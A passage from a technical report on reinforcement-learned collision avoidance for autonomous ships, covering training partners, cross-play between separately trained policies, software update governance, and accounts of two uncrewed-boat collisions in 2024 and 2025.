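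A policy can also acquire thresholds that nobody chose. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Heiberg and colleagues (2020) found that their trained ship passed behind a crossing vessel when it reasonably could, but crossed ahead when the other vessel approached from more than 45 degrees. The ship left a good margin, and they considered the behaviour sensible. But another maker's ship could discover this threshold only by meeting theirs.

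### The other ships in the simulator

The simplest training partner is a ship that holds a fixed course whatever the policy does. Training with it teaches the policy the cautious habit of doing all the avoiding, but gives it no practice with ships that also take evasive action. The Genoa simulations showed how two ships can get into trouble when each assumes the other will hold its course.

Ships replayed from recorded traffic look more realistic, but they can't react to the ship that a policy is steering. Pham and colleagues used about 141 million AIS records from 2024, covering more than 30,000 vessels. The policy steers one ship while the others repeat their recorded tracks, which their crews chose in response to the ship that was actually there. If the policy stays close to that ship's track, the others keep clear of it even if it hasn't learned to avoid them. When it strays, a vessel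 whose crew would have moved away can hit it.

The learned policies in this simulator reached most of their destinations but collided in 20 to 45% of runs, where a collision means that two hulls overlapped. Adding a safety layer that forecasts the traffic a short way ahead and corrects the policy's action reduced this to 1 to 3%. Collisions generally became more common when copies of one policy steered all the ships, plausibly because the recorded crews had been doing some of the avoiding.

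Training a policy with copies of itself, called self-play, gives it traffic that reacts to what it does. Lin and colleagues train a single policy this way for every vessel in a port, starting with one vessel and adding more as the policy improves. Self-play works well for a port that owns all the boats, but the policy can come to rely on habits that only its copies share.

A fourth option is a scripted ship that follows the traffic rules. The model in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* is meant for this. In simulations where every ship used it, no ships collided and about 97% reached their goals. A policy trained among such ships would learn to deal with one research team's reading of the rules, including its timing.

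A small calculation shows how much the partner can matter. Suppose two ships of equal speed meet exactly head-on, 4 miles apart, and should pass each other at 1 mile. If they turn to starboard at once, by angles θ₁ and θ₂, the earlier formula for a head-on meeting becomes

CPA = D × sin((θ₁ + θ₂)/2).

Policy P has practised with copies of itself, and each copy turns 14.5 degrees. Policy Q has practised with ships on straight lines, so it turns 29 degrees. Policy R has practised among ships that always did all the avoiding, and it holds its course. Each policy passes at 1 mile in its own training traffic. Together they do less well:

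| Passing distance (nautical miles) | Meets P | Meets Q | Meets R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P turns 14.5° | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Q turns 29° | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| R holds its course | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Real policies keep observing and would have several minutes to correct themselves. Rule 14 also forbids R's behaviour in a head-on meeting. In a crossing, though, the stand-on vessel should hold course, and a give-way vessel that, like P, leaves half of the avoiding turn to the other ship would turn too little.

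### Searching for traffic that makes a policy fail

Random traffic contains few difficult encounters, so a policy can train for a long time without practising them. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* describes a way to search for them. The method expresses the give-way rules as formulas and calculates how close the policy came to breaking them. A search program then varies the other ship's speed changes and turns, making up to 320 attempts per encounter to get the policy to break a rule. Training continues on a pool of 1,024 such encounters, with new ones replacing the oldest.

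The other ship has to follow the rules, so that any breach is the policy's fault. When the other ship is the stand-on vessel, it holds its course and speed. In a head-on meeting, it turns about 20 degrees to starboard and later turns back. The search chooses this scripted ship's moves, and no trained policy steers it.

The team compared three versions of the search with ordinary training on random traffic:

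| | Trained on random traffic | Trained on searched traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Reached destination, random test traffic | 75% | 44–47% |
| Followed the rule when it applied, random test traffic | 78% | 89–90% |
| Followed the rule when it applied, searched test traffic | 36% | 72–73% |

The last row makes the method look better than it probably is. The searched test encounters came from the pools built while training the policies in the right-hand column, so those policies had practised on similar encounters. The improvement from 78% to about 90% on random traffic is the fairer comparison and still substantial. The drop in arrivals is also large. Running out of time is not dangerous in itself, but a shipowner would want it fixed, and changing the reward to fix it could undo some of the improvement.

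The method also finds only the kinds of difficulty that the script allows. A stand-on vessel that uses its Rule 17 permission and slows down early, like ship B in the first worked example, cannot occur in this training. The team had a good reason to keep the traffic simple, because with more than one adversarial ship it is easy to create encounters in which the policy must break some rule whatever it does. The search would penalize the policy for something it could not avoid.

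### From simulation to a real vessel

*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap, between simulated and real water. Its policy receives a map-like picture of the ship's surroundings and a short history of observations, and chooses among 18 headings. A filter first removes the headings that would lead to a collision within a set time if the other ships kept their current velocity.

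The simulation used simple traffic on maps 2 kilometres across, with three stationary obstacles and three that moved in loops at constant speed and did not react to anything. The policy reached its goal in 93% of tests along a coastline and 90% in a port, with three training runs per method and ten tests of each. A version rewarded for following the COLREGs did so in 83% and 77%.

That comparison defined success as arriving without a collision, and the reward that Cui and colleagues describe for their policy has no term for the traffic rules. Breaking a rule did not hurt the policy's results in these tests, because no other ship was relying on it to follow the rules. The ranking might be different among ships that do rely on them.

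The researchers then tested the policy at sea on a 17-ton uncrewed vessel, without further training. It steered the vessel at a fixed 10 knots, with a safety operator on board, and avoided collisions. The coastline and fixed obstacles were virtual, copied from the simulation, but the positions of nearby vessels were real and came from AIS. The published results show tracks but don't count encounters with those vessels, so the trial is good evidence that the policy can handle a real hull but weak evidence of how it responds to other traffic.

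Still, the way they prepared the policy to move from simulation to the sea is useful here. During training they randomly varied the ocean current and slightly disturbed the sensor readings and commands, so that the policy could not depend on one exact version of the physics. At sea, a policy trained without this variation steered an oscillating path. They also varied the other vessels' routes and speeds, but those vessels never responded to the ship being trained. Adding responses and varying them would be the equivalent step for meeting another maker's ship.

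### Boats that evolve as a team

Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, trained teams of small boats to rescue simulated swimmers. Each boat has its own population of 50 neural networks, but the populations are trained together. The method draws one network from each population, tests them as a team, and keeps the networks that contributed most. A boat's contribution is the number of swimmers the team rescued minus the number it would have rescued without that boat, so networks are selected for how well they work with their teammates. This is coevolution, a relative of reinforcement learning that selects and mutates whole networks instead of gradually adjusting a single network.

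A separate hand-written program on each boat scores possible headings and speeds for rule-following, so the boats did not have to learn the traffic rules. Each boat combines those scores with the learned ones. The trials on the water also used a safety filter, meant to keep a boat 13 metres from another boat even if the other turned hard towards it at full speed.

Two of the trials included an unfamiliar boat whose human operator deliberately broke the rules and got in the way. Training had included nothing like it. In two runs without this boat, the evolved four-boat team had no close encounters (under 8 metres) and one near miss (under 4 metres). In two runs with it, there were six close encounters and one near miss. There were no collisions, and the team still rescued 17 or 18 of 20 swimmers in five minutes, compared with 19 in each run without the boat.

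This is one of the few real tests of learned marine behaviour against unfamiliar boats, and the result is encouraging. However, it involves very few runs, and the hand-written parts probably account for most of the safety. Even with these parts, the boats did not keep the intended distance. Across all the trials on the water, including those with a hand-designed rescue behaviour, boats came within 8 metres of each other in 13 of 14 runs. River currents may partly explain this. The study suggests a sensible design in which only the mission is learned, and the rules sit in a layer that several makers could share and inspect.

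### Private conventions

*Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance* (Wang and Zhao, 2024) gives the best example of what ships can learn when they train together. Its two simulated ships could not observe each other and had to exchange messages of three numbers, whose meaning they learned during training. The give-way ship was rewarded for turning right, but the stand-on ship was not rewarded for holding its course.

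The researchers were surprised that the stand-on ship also took evasive action in every type of encounter. When they fixed its rudder so it could only go straight, the give-way ship used larger rudder angles. The difference in success rates was not statistically significant, so sharing the evasive action was one of at least two solutions that worked about equally well. Wang and Zhao argue that the stand-on ship's action complies with Rule 17, which requires a stand-on vessel to act when a collision is close. This interpretation seems generous, because the rule treats such action as an exception and these ships did it routinely.

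The pair never met an outside ship. A give-way ship trained with a helpful partner might turn too little when the other ship holds its course. A ship from another training run would also probably give the three numbers different meanings.

Researchers in cooperative AI call such a habit a convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes it as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour, such as driving on the right, that is enough for them to coordinate once it is known. Copies of one policy settle on conventions easily, because many choices work as long as both copies make the same one. Early in training, the pair favours one choice by chance, the reward reinforces it, and nothing later shows that it was arbitrary. A second training run may settle on a different choice.

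*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) credits a 2020 challenge built on the card game Hanabi with showing that policies that scored well together failed with partners from other training runs. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes the same problem in a cooking game, where agents trained together learned to put an ingredient on the middle counter as a message. With an unfamiliar partner, some agents stalled completely and others kept delivering the wrong recipe.

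Cross-play is how researchers detect the problem. They train several policies separately, pair them up and compare the scores with those that each policy gets alongside its own training partner. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the score of two policies A and B as

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A first, B second) + J(B first, A second)],

where J is the average total reward. For ships in a crossing, "first" and "second" could be the give-way and stand-on roles. Testing both matters, because A may give way perfectly well to B while B gives way badly to A. The gap between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score measures how much the policies depend on private conventions. For ships, the score of the worst pairing should stand beside the average, since one pairing that collides can disappear in a good average.

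### What helps with unfamiliar partners

Other-Play, an early remedy from 2020, trains agents so that they cannot rely on arbitrary choices between interchangeable options, such as which of two identical levers to pull. Wolski and colleagues tested how well this works when agents are trained with different versions of the code. They trained 176 policies with 22 versions in a cooperative game called Yokai, and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Policies averaged 4.89 points in cross-play with policies from the same version and 4.85 with policies from different versions, which is no meaningful difference.

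Small differences in code may not matter much if ship makers agree on a training method. But every policy in the test used Other-Play, and ship makers have no such agreement. Other-Play was also less successful in *OvercookedV2*, where it helped in most kitchen layouts, but scores stayed far below those of agents that had trained together.

Another approach is to train each ship with many different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the aim as keeping a policy from fitting one partner's strategy too closely. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In *OvercookedV2*, the method of this kind scored well below ordinary self-play, even when its agents played with their own training partners. The researchers used a fairly small set of partners and thought a larger one might help. None of the methods they tried solved the game.

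The most encouraging result comes from driving. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took a policy that had learned from human drivers in one city and adapted it to another through self-play. They did this with five random seeds, then tested the resulting policies together in traffic (cross-play). For policies moved from Singapore to Boston, the success rate in cross-play was within half a percentage point of the rate in self-play at every stage they compared.

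All five policies had the same reward and simulator. They also started from the same policy, which imitated human drivers, and training penalised them for moving far from it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cars from independent developers would coordinate well, but it does suggest that a common starting point can keep self-play from producing habits that other policies don't share. Ship makers could try something similar with AIS records of human crews, although their policies would also learn local customs from the data.

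### How far ships resemble these games

Ships have a public rulebook, the COLREGs, which most of these games lack, so two ships meeting head-on don't need to invent a convention about which way to turn. Private conventions are more likely to form around what the COLREGs don't specify: how early to act, how far to turn, and when a stand-on vessel stops waiting. Other-Play would probably help little with these, because it shuffles interchangeable options, and acting at 6 minutes is not interchangeable with acting at 12.

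The driving study also suggests that agreeing on the basic rule may not help much. A policy trained in Boston, where cars drive on the right, succeeded in only 42% of runs in Singapore, where they drive on the left. Mirroring the Singapore map to put traffic on the familiar side raised this to just 44%. Road layout and how vehicles interact accounted for most of the difficulty.

Ships manoeuvre slowly, so a policy has minutes to notice that another ship is not behaving as its training partners did, whereas an agent in a game may have only one move. But a ship's turn also takes time to show on radar, and a late correction may not be enough. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that agents that have not trained together need signals that each can still interpret. The large, early turn that Rule 8 calls for is such a signal, and training could reward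 it directly.

Agents in these games also share one score, while two ships have separate destinations and owners. Both ships lose badly from a collision, so the games capture the most important part of the problem, but they leave out each ship's incentive to save time by letting the other give way.

No published study appears to have tested separately trained ship policies in cross-play, at least among the preprints where much of this research comes out. The gap between self-play and cross-play for ships is therefore unknown. Much of what a first test needs already exists. In the simulator of Pham and colleagues, learned policies can control several ships in the same traffic. The falsification team trained forty policies, with ten random seeds for each of four kinds, and could pair them in head-on meetings, where both ships must give way. Testing crossings would first require training policies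 for the stand-on role.

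## Ships whose behaviour changes after they enter service

Cross-play between two makers' policies shows how those two versions behave together. The result holds only until either maker changes its software, which will probably happen many times over a ship's working life.

### Settings, retraining and learning on board

The simplest change is to a setting. Raising AIM's trigger from 12 to 18 minutes can make a ship manoeuvre six minutes earlier without any new code. Rule changes also alter how ships behave. If a coastal state moves a traffic lane, every maker has to adjust its software, and they may not all do so on the same day.

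A maker can also retrain a policy ashore on data from its fleet and send the new version to every ship. *Industry standard software maintenance of shipboard equipment*, from the shipowners' association BIMCO, covers maintenance over a communication link, so a fleet's behaviour could change without a technician boarding any ship.

With on-board learning, a ship's policy changes in response to that ship's own experience, so two sister ships that left the yard with identical software would gradually come to behave differently.

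Changed settings and software updates are routine at sea. Retraining is also permitted, and the French classification society Bureau Veritas lists it as regular maintenance in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Makers publish little about whether they retrain collision-avoidance software already in service, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

On-board learning of when and how to avoid other ships still appears to be only a proposal. The Bureau Veritas guidelines don't rule it out, but they recommend that a qualified expert supervise it continuously. They also call for limits on exploration, in which a learning system tries unfamiliar actions to find out what happens. Near another ship, the system could try a turn that the other crew has no reason to expect.

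### Learning among ships that are also learning

Reinforcement learning works best when the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same result on average. More practice then improves the estimate of that result, and the policy settles. But the result of a ship's action depends on what other ships do. If they are learning too, the result changes while training is still improving the estimate. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

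Self-play has the same difficulty, but one team controls every copy and can stop to check the outcome before any ship goes to sea. Makers with ships in service do not have this control over each other. Maker A may retrain its policy to suit maker B's current ships, and B may release a new version before A has finished testing.

### The waiting game

A small game with made-up numbers shows what this can lead to. Two ships approach each other, and neither has a role that settles which should act. Each can turn early or wait. The table gives the minutes one ship loses.

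| | Other ship turns early | Other ship waits |
|---|---|---|
| This ship turns early | 4 | 3 |
| This ship waits | 0 | 100 |

If both ships turn early, each is slightly worse off than if only one had turned, because together they make more room than they need. The 100 represents a late emergency manoeuvre with some chance of damage.

If q is the share of other ships that wait, the average losses are

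turning early: 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q  and  waiting: 100q.

Waiting loses less time on average than turning early when q is below 4/101, or about 4%. In cautious traffic, where almost everyone turns early, a ship that learns from experience will therefore learn to wait. As more ships do so, the advantage shrinks, disappearing at about 4%. If all ships settle at that rate, both ships wait in (4/101)² of encounters, or about one in 640. In return, each ship saves only about two seconds on average, losing 3.96 minutes instead of the 4 it would lose if everyone always turned early.

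Traffic may not settle if makers retrain whole fleets at once. Suppose 2% of ships wait, so a ship loses 2 minutes on average by waiting and 3.98 by turning. A maker with a tenth of all ships tries a waiting policy on a few of them. The trial goes well, and the maker installs the policy on the rest. About 12% of ships now wait, and a ship that waits loses nearly 12 minutes on average. If a second maker of the same size has done the same, the share is about 22%, and both ships wait in one encounter in 21. Both trials gave accurate results for the traffic at the time, but the full releases changed that traffic. At the next retraining, both makers have good reason to go back to turning early. If they do, waiting becomes attractive again.

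A heavier penalty for dangerous encounters makes them rarer. If both ships lose 1,000 minutes instead of 100 when they both wait, the break-even share falls to 0.4%, and both wait in only about one encounter in 63,000. Makers can write such a penalty into the training reward. But if only one maker does, its ships will nearly always turn early, and a less careful maker's ships can save time by waiting for them to turn.

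### What fixed roles change

The COLREGs avoid this game in most crossings and overtakings by giving the two ships different roles. The give-way ship turns and loses 3 minutes, while the stand-on ship holds its course and loses nothing. Neither gains by switching, since the give-way ship would lose 100 by waiting and the stand-on ship would lose 4 by turning. The average loss falls to 1.5 minutes per ship, and the ships never both wait.

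Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship can still act late if the give-way ship does not give way. If such late action prevents an emergency in more than 97% of encounters, a give-way ship loses less than 3 minutes on average by ignoring its duty, and its policy could learn to do so. The reward should therefore penalise a ship for ignoring its duty, even when the other ship prevents any harm.

Roles also work only if both ships agree on which ship has which role. Suppose ship B approaches from ship A's starboard side, close to the 22.5-degree line that separates crossing from overtaking. A's software measures 23 degrees and B's measures 22. A expects B to keep clear as the overtaking ship, and B expects A to give way in a crossing, so both hold their course. A small compass error, or A's bow swinging in a swell, could cause this disagreement. It would be harmless on A's port side, because B has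 to keep clear there in either case.

Rule 13 requires a ship in any doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is, but, as in head-on meetings, software with a sharp boundary never classes a case as doubtful. If each ship independently mistook its role in 1% of encounters, both would hold their course in about one encounter in 100, roughly six times as often as in the game without roles. This figure is probably too high, because real ships would have time to detect and correct many of these mistakes. Still, a ship that treats the wrong role as certain can be more dangerous than one operating without assigned roles.

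A ship whose software does register doubt faces the waiting game again. With the losses in the table, it should wait only if it estimates at least a 96% chance that the other ship will turn. If other ships nearly always turn when in doubt, a learning ship's estimate can rise that high, and waiting becomes the better choice again. Learned habits probably matter most where the roles are unclear, as in fog or among three or more ships.

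### Training data from other autonomous ships

Makers that retrain their policies need records of real traffic, and AIS is an obvious source. Bureau Veritas uses an AIS dataset from 2022 to 2024 as one of its examples of development data. But AIS data does not show whether an officer or a program chose a manoeuvre, so a crewed merchant ship with HiNAS Control switched on would look much like one without it.

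As such software spreads, makers that train on recent traffic will increasingly be training on each other's programs and on their own. Small biases could then build up. Suppose human crews give way 12 minutes before the closest point of approach. Each year, makers copy the average timing in the latest data, but a reward for short voyages makes their new policies act 10% later than that average. If a is the share of autonomous ships in the data and x is their current timing in minutes, their next timing is

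0.9 × [12(1 − a) + a × x].

After many rounds, the timing settles at 10.7 minutes if 10% of the ships are autonomous, 9.8 minutes at 50%, and 5.7 minutes at 90%. In the last case, ships give way less than half as early as human crews do, although no maker chose this. The human crews in the data limit the drift, but less so as their share falls. A bias towards caution would shift the timing earlier instead. Crews might change their habits in response, which this calculation leaves out.

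The loop could make ships easier for others to predict, because makers that learn from the same traffic might move towards a common timing. Makers could avoid the drift by continuing to use older records of human crews, but those would become less representative each year. Porathe's proposed AIS marker for autonomous mode would let them separate autonomous tracks from human ones. The Bureau Veritas guidelines already call for a statement of each dataset's source and likely biases. Their AIS example lists a shortage of smaller vessels as the bias, and it would be useful to add the share of ships under automatic control.

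### What an update has to go through

*Computer-based systems* (2023), from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), sets out the basic rules for changing ship software. Before a change, someone must analyse its likely impact and decide which tests it needs and who must be informed or give approval. Every version needs a unique identity. Tests after installation must show that the change works and has not damaged anything else. The ship must be able to return to the previous version, and a change record must list what was done and why. New parameter values count as changes, so moving a trigger from 12 to 18 minutes would fall under the same procedure.

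These rules exclude navigation systems that come under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) fills much of this gap for ships in its class by extending the software rules to autonomous functions. It explicitly counts revising a learned model as a change. For medium- or high-risk functions, developers must record model versions, submit their upgrade procedure for review, monitor performance and define what will trigger retraining.

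High-risk functions also need simulations, trials and an operating envelope that defines the conditions and inputs the model can handle. If the model leaves that envelope, the system must raise an alert and reduce the risk, for example by making a fail-safe manoeuvre or handing control to an operator.

Bureau Veritas recommends that every update go through each stage of the system's life cycle again, from data checks to validation. A change that affects the system's operating context, such as where and under what conditions the ship may sail, needs new approval.

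These procedures in effect freeze a learned component between approved updates. They are poorly suited to on-board learning, because a version number no longer identifies how a ship behaves once its policy has changed itself. DNV warns that each data point an AI system collects could invalidate a certificate that would normally last three to five years. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes continuous assurance instead.

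The checks have limits even for ordinary retraining. Under the IACS rules, a classification society generally reviews changes at the annual survey, so an update that needs no prior approval could be in use for months before an outsider looks at it. Side effects are also harder to test for in a neural network, because retraining can alter all of its internal values. Retraining that improves performance at night might also change how the ship behaves in a daytime crossing, and a fixed set of tests would reveal this only if it included a similar crossing. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American Bureau of Shipping, notes that autonomous navigation has no common benchmark, so each maker's tests may miss different problems.

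### Effects on other makers' ships

None of this guidance directly addresses how one maker's update affects other makers' ships. The IACS impact analysis covers whether to inform other stakeholders, but for a ship in service these are typically the supplier, service companies, the owner and the classification society. The American Bureau of Shipping includes interactions with other vessels in the purpose of its requirements, but its rules on changes deal with risks to the system and to the ship that carries it.

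The Bureau Veritas guidelines call for an assessment of effects on human rights and psychological well-being, but not of effects on other ships' software. Their sample maintenance report describes an update to help a system detect small vessels at night and in fog. The ship's operators get eight days' notice and the team monitoring the system also gets a report, but nobody on other ships is told. IMO's *Draft guidelines for software maintenance of shipboard navigation and communication equipment* (2025) would help crews know what software is installed on their own ship, but would not inform the ships they meet.

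Monitoring provides some indirect protection. Bureau Veritas recommends watching for data drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives. If another maker's ships start turning later in an encounter, a good monitor might detect the difference. But the updated ships would already be at sea by then, and AIS doesn't identify the software behind the change.

Planned work may not close the gap. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* (2026) announces new recommendations on risk assessment and communications, but none specifically on learned software. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026) argues that existing IMO rules and the MASS Code are not enough to assess AI in navigation equipment, and proposes developing standards in 2027 and 2028. The proposed topics include data quality, robustness, human oversight and traceability. Robustness could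 cover encounters between different makers' systems, but the proposal does not mention them.

A useful first step would be to include other makers as stakeholders in the IACS impact analysis. A maker planning to change when its ships give way would then at least have to consider whether to tell the others.

### Whether to freeze or adapt

Software that doesn't change after a ship enters service is easier for everyone else to deal with. Other makers can test their own systems against it, investigators can rerun it after an accident, and officers who meet the ship every day can learn how it behaves.

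If only some ships have their software frozen, others can still learn to wait for the other ship to turn first. When 90% of ships have frozen software that always turns early, the number of waiting ships among the remaining 10% can still grow to 4% of all traffic. Both ships will then wait in one encounter in 640, as before. The rate falls only when more than 96% of ships are frozen in this way.

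Frozen software also keeps its defects. ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023) accepts that with autonomous navigation, "you won't know until you use it". Some dangerous encounters will first appear in service, and if the maker cannot update the policy, every ship running it keeps the same weakness. Traffic changes too, so a policy trained among human crews may become less safe as more of the ships it meets are autonomous, even though the policy has not changed.

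These are good arguments for retraining but weaker ones for learning on board. A maker can collect data at sea, correct the policy ashore, test it and send every ship the same identifiable version. On-board learning would be faster, but other makers could not know which behaviour to test against.

Some parts of a system can change more freely than others. Better detection of small boats at night should help almost everyone. Other ships depend much more on when a ship gives way, how far it turns and when it stops standing on, so makers should change these behaviours rarely and announce the changes in advance. Mistakes in these behaviours are also harder to undo, because by the time a maker restores its previous version, other makers may have trained their policies on the new one.

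## Two collisions involving uncrewed boats, in 2024 and 2025

The two best-documented collisions involving uncrewed boats happened in 2024 and 2025. In August 2024, a motorboat on Lake Erie ran over an uncrewed research craft that the motorboat's driver never saw. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, one company's uncrewed boat ran into a rival's boat that had stalled. The publicly known causes of both are simpler than two makers' software misjudging each other, and no published investigation appears to have traced a collision at sea to that problem.

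Nobody has shown that learned behaviour caused either collision, and the craft on Lake Erie could not avoid other vessels by itself. The collisions are mainly evidence about two assumptions in most of the simulations: that vessels can detect each other, and that their engines and steering do what their software commands.

### The collision off California

Reuters revealed the California collision in August 2025, using videos and interviews with people familiar with the Navy's programme. It happened during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies, American companies that compete for the same Navy work.

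Reuters did not report which boat hit the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) compared the footage with the companies' known designs. The drifting grey boat appears to be Saronic's Corsair, and the black boat that struck it appears to be BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC. DroneXL (2025) also says BlackSea's boat hit Saronic's, but it draws on the Reuters report, so it adds little independent support. BlackSea's boat very probably struck Saronic's, although both companies and the Navy declined to comment to Reuters.

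In the video, the black boat approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides over the other boat's bow and appears to continue on its course. The clip is brief, but it suggests that neither software nor an operator stopped the black boat right after the impact.

Whether a person or software was steering is not public. According to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), operators can drive a GARC manually or give it a target to follow by radar, and can control several as a swarm. The collision is evidence about collision-avoidance software only if software was steering, in which case it failed in one of the easiest cases, a stationary object in open water. Either way, the cause was not two systems wrongly predicting each other's movements, because the stalled boat could not manoeuvre and only the moving one could have prevented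 the collision.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both this collision and the earlier towing accident. The source said the problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This single account does not specify which problems contributed to which accident.

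After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris. The defence contractor had supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause does not establish that this software caused the collision. The Pentagon has not explained its decision, and Reuters did not report that L3Harris software was steering either boat at the time. L3Harris told Reuters that it stands behind the safety of its product.

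### The towing accident

Much more is known about the accident on 23 June 2025, a few weeks earlier. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person had sent the command or a technical fault had caused it.

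Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* describes what went wrong, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The boats were GARCs, and the test was meant to compare two autonomy programs for them, one from L3Harris and one from the defence company Anduril. During the tow, the engines should have been in neutral with autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that removed the safety lock on autonomy mode, and the mode came on in a boat running the L3Harris program. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

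In autonomy mode, the boat had to stay at least 80 metres from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat. The towline was almost certainly shorter than that in a harbour, which would have left the boat no way to obey the rule. The boat sped away, surged and slowed, and swung from one side of the towboat to the other until the towboat capsized. A similar problem arose in the Genoa simulations once two ships were inside the planner's half-mile limit. A system with a minimum safety distance also needs a rule for what to do when something is already too close, and near a person or a towline the best choice will often be to cut the engine.

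The uncrewed boat later turned back and advanced quickly on the capsized towboat, for reasons Manson describes as still unclear. The captain had no way to take control of it. Another towboat's captain steered between the two, and a third boat pulled the man from the water. The episode lasted about three minutes.

Afterwards the team gave the boats a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind, and made them display their operating mode prominently. Rival companies also began sharing safety lessons. These findings all concern the towing accident, and no comparable account of the July collision appears to be public. Both types of boat are still in use. By late July 2026, US forces had used three Corsairs in a strike on the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, and the Navy had used a GARC in a live-fire exercise off Hawaii.

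### Three layers of control

Such a boat has three layers of control, which helps explain the anonymous source's remark about onboard systems and external software. The lowest layer, hull control, turns a commanded heading and speed into rudder and throttle settings, and reports back on the engine, steering and power supply. The autonomy software above it chooses the heading and speed from the mission and the sensor data. A remote operator, the top layer, sets the mission, changes the mode and can take over by radio.

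On the GARCs in the June test, the lower two layers came from different companies. BlackSea built the boats, and L3Harris or Anduril supplied the autonomy software. An operator on the dock, whose employer is not publicly known, could unlock autonomy mode remotely.

Two layers that each work alone can still fail where they connect. Suppose hull control shuts down the engine after a fault, but the report never reaches the autonomy software, which continues to send other boats in the group a planned speed of 10 knots. After 30 seconds, those boats would place the stalled one about 154 metres ahead of its true position. A GARC at 22 knots covers about 340 metres in the same time. Nobody has reported that this happened in July 2025, but a failure inside one boat can give the software on another boat false information in this way.

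### What a common interface settles

The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, or UMAA, is a set of specifications for the messages that pass between the parts of an uncrewed vessel's control system. It groups the messages by function, such as manoeuvring, engineering, sensing and mission management, and defines each message's contents and units. A component that receives a command reports whether it is carrying out the command, has completed it or has failed. The Navy can then replace one company's autonomy software with another's without rebuilding the rest of the boat.

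Such a standard can prevent some of the breakdowns the anonymous source described. It requires companies to use the same units for speed, and a failed command should produce a failure report. Reuters did not report whether the boats in these tests used UMAA, so it is unclear whether the standard would have helped.

It would probably not have stopped the dock operator's message, which was a valid command sent by mistake. Preventing that requires a rule about who may send a command and when, such as one that keeps autonomy mode locked while a boat is under tow. UMAA also lets each maker choose how its program makes decisions, so two programs could exchange identical messages with their hulls and still give way at different times, one at 6 minutes and the other at 12.

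L3Harris said after the towing accident that its software had controlled a mix of craft from different manufacturers. Running one company's program on many hulls is useful to a navy, but an interface inside each boat does not solve the separate problem of boats with different companies' programs meeting at sea.

### How a stopped boat can show its state

The COLREGs already have a category, "vessel not under command", for a ship that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. Such a ship shows two black balls by day or two red lights at night, and under Rule 18, engine-driven vessels must keep out of its way.

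This system works poorly for small uncrewed boats. Rule 27 exempts most vessels under 12 metres from showing these signals, and a GARC is about 5 metres long. Large ships can also broadcast "not under command" over AIS, but the simpler transponders common on small boats have no field for it. An uncrewed boat also has no officer aboard to notice a breakdown and switch on the signal. It has to detect its own failure, and the fault that stopped it may also disable the signal.

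It would be more reliable to use a separate unit with its own battery that starts signalling when the main system's regular messages stop. Other boats' software should also stop projecting a boat's old course once its position reports stop. Both measures would cause some false alarms when a radio link drops out, but an unnecessary detour does little harm.

The signal should also distinguish a disabled boat from one that may start moving. Officials were trying to fix the stalled boat when the other hit it, so it could have restarted at any moment. The towing accident showed the danger of an unexpected start. The mode display added after that accident helps people nearby, but software on another vessel would need the same information by radio, perhaps alongside the planned routes that ships would exchange under some proposals. Even then, a signal would have prevented the July collision only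 if the moving boat or its operator could have received it and acted on it.

### The Lake Erie collision

The second case involved a SeaTrac SP-48, a surfboard-shaped research craft 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long that belonged to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency. NOAA researchers positioned it off Monroe, Michigan, on the evening of 10 August 2024. They planned to collect water samples and monitor harmful algal blooms the next morning, according to WTOL, a local broadcaster.

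The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in October 2026, and The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes them in detail. At about 19:12, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots ran over the research craft, which jammed in one of the motorboat's propellers. The impact threw the driver to the deck, causing minor injuries. The craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the motorboat needed about $100,000 of repairs.

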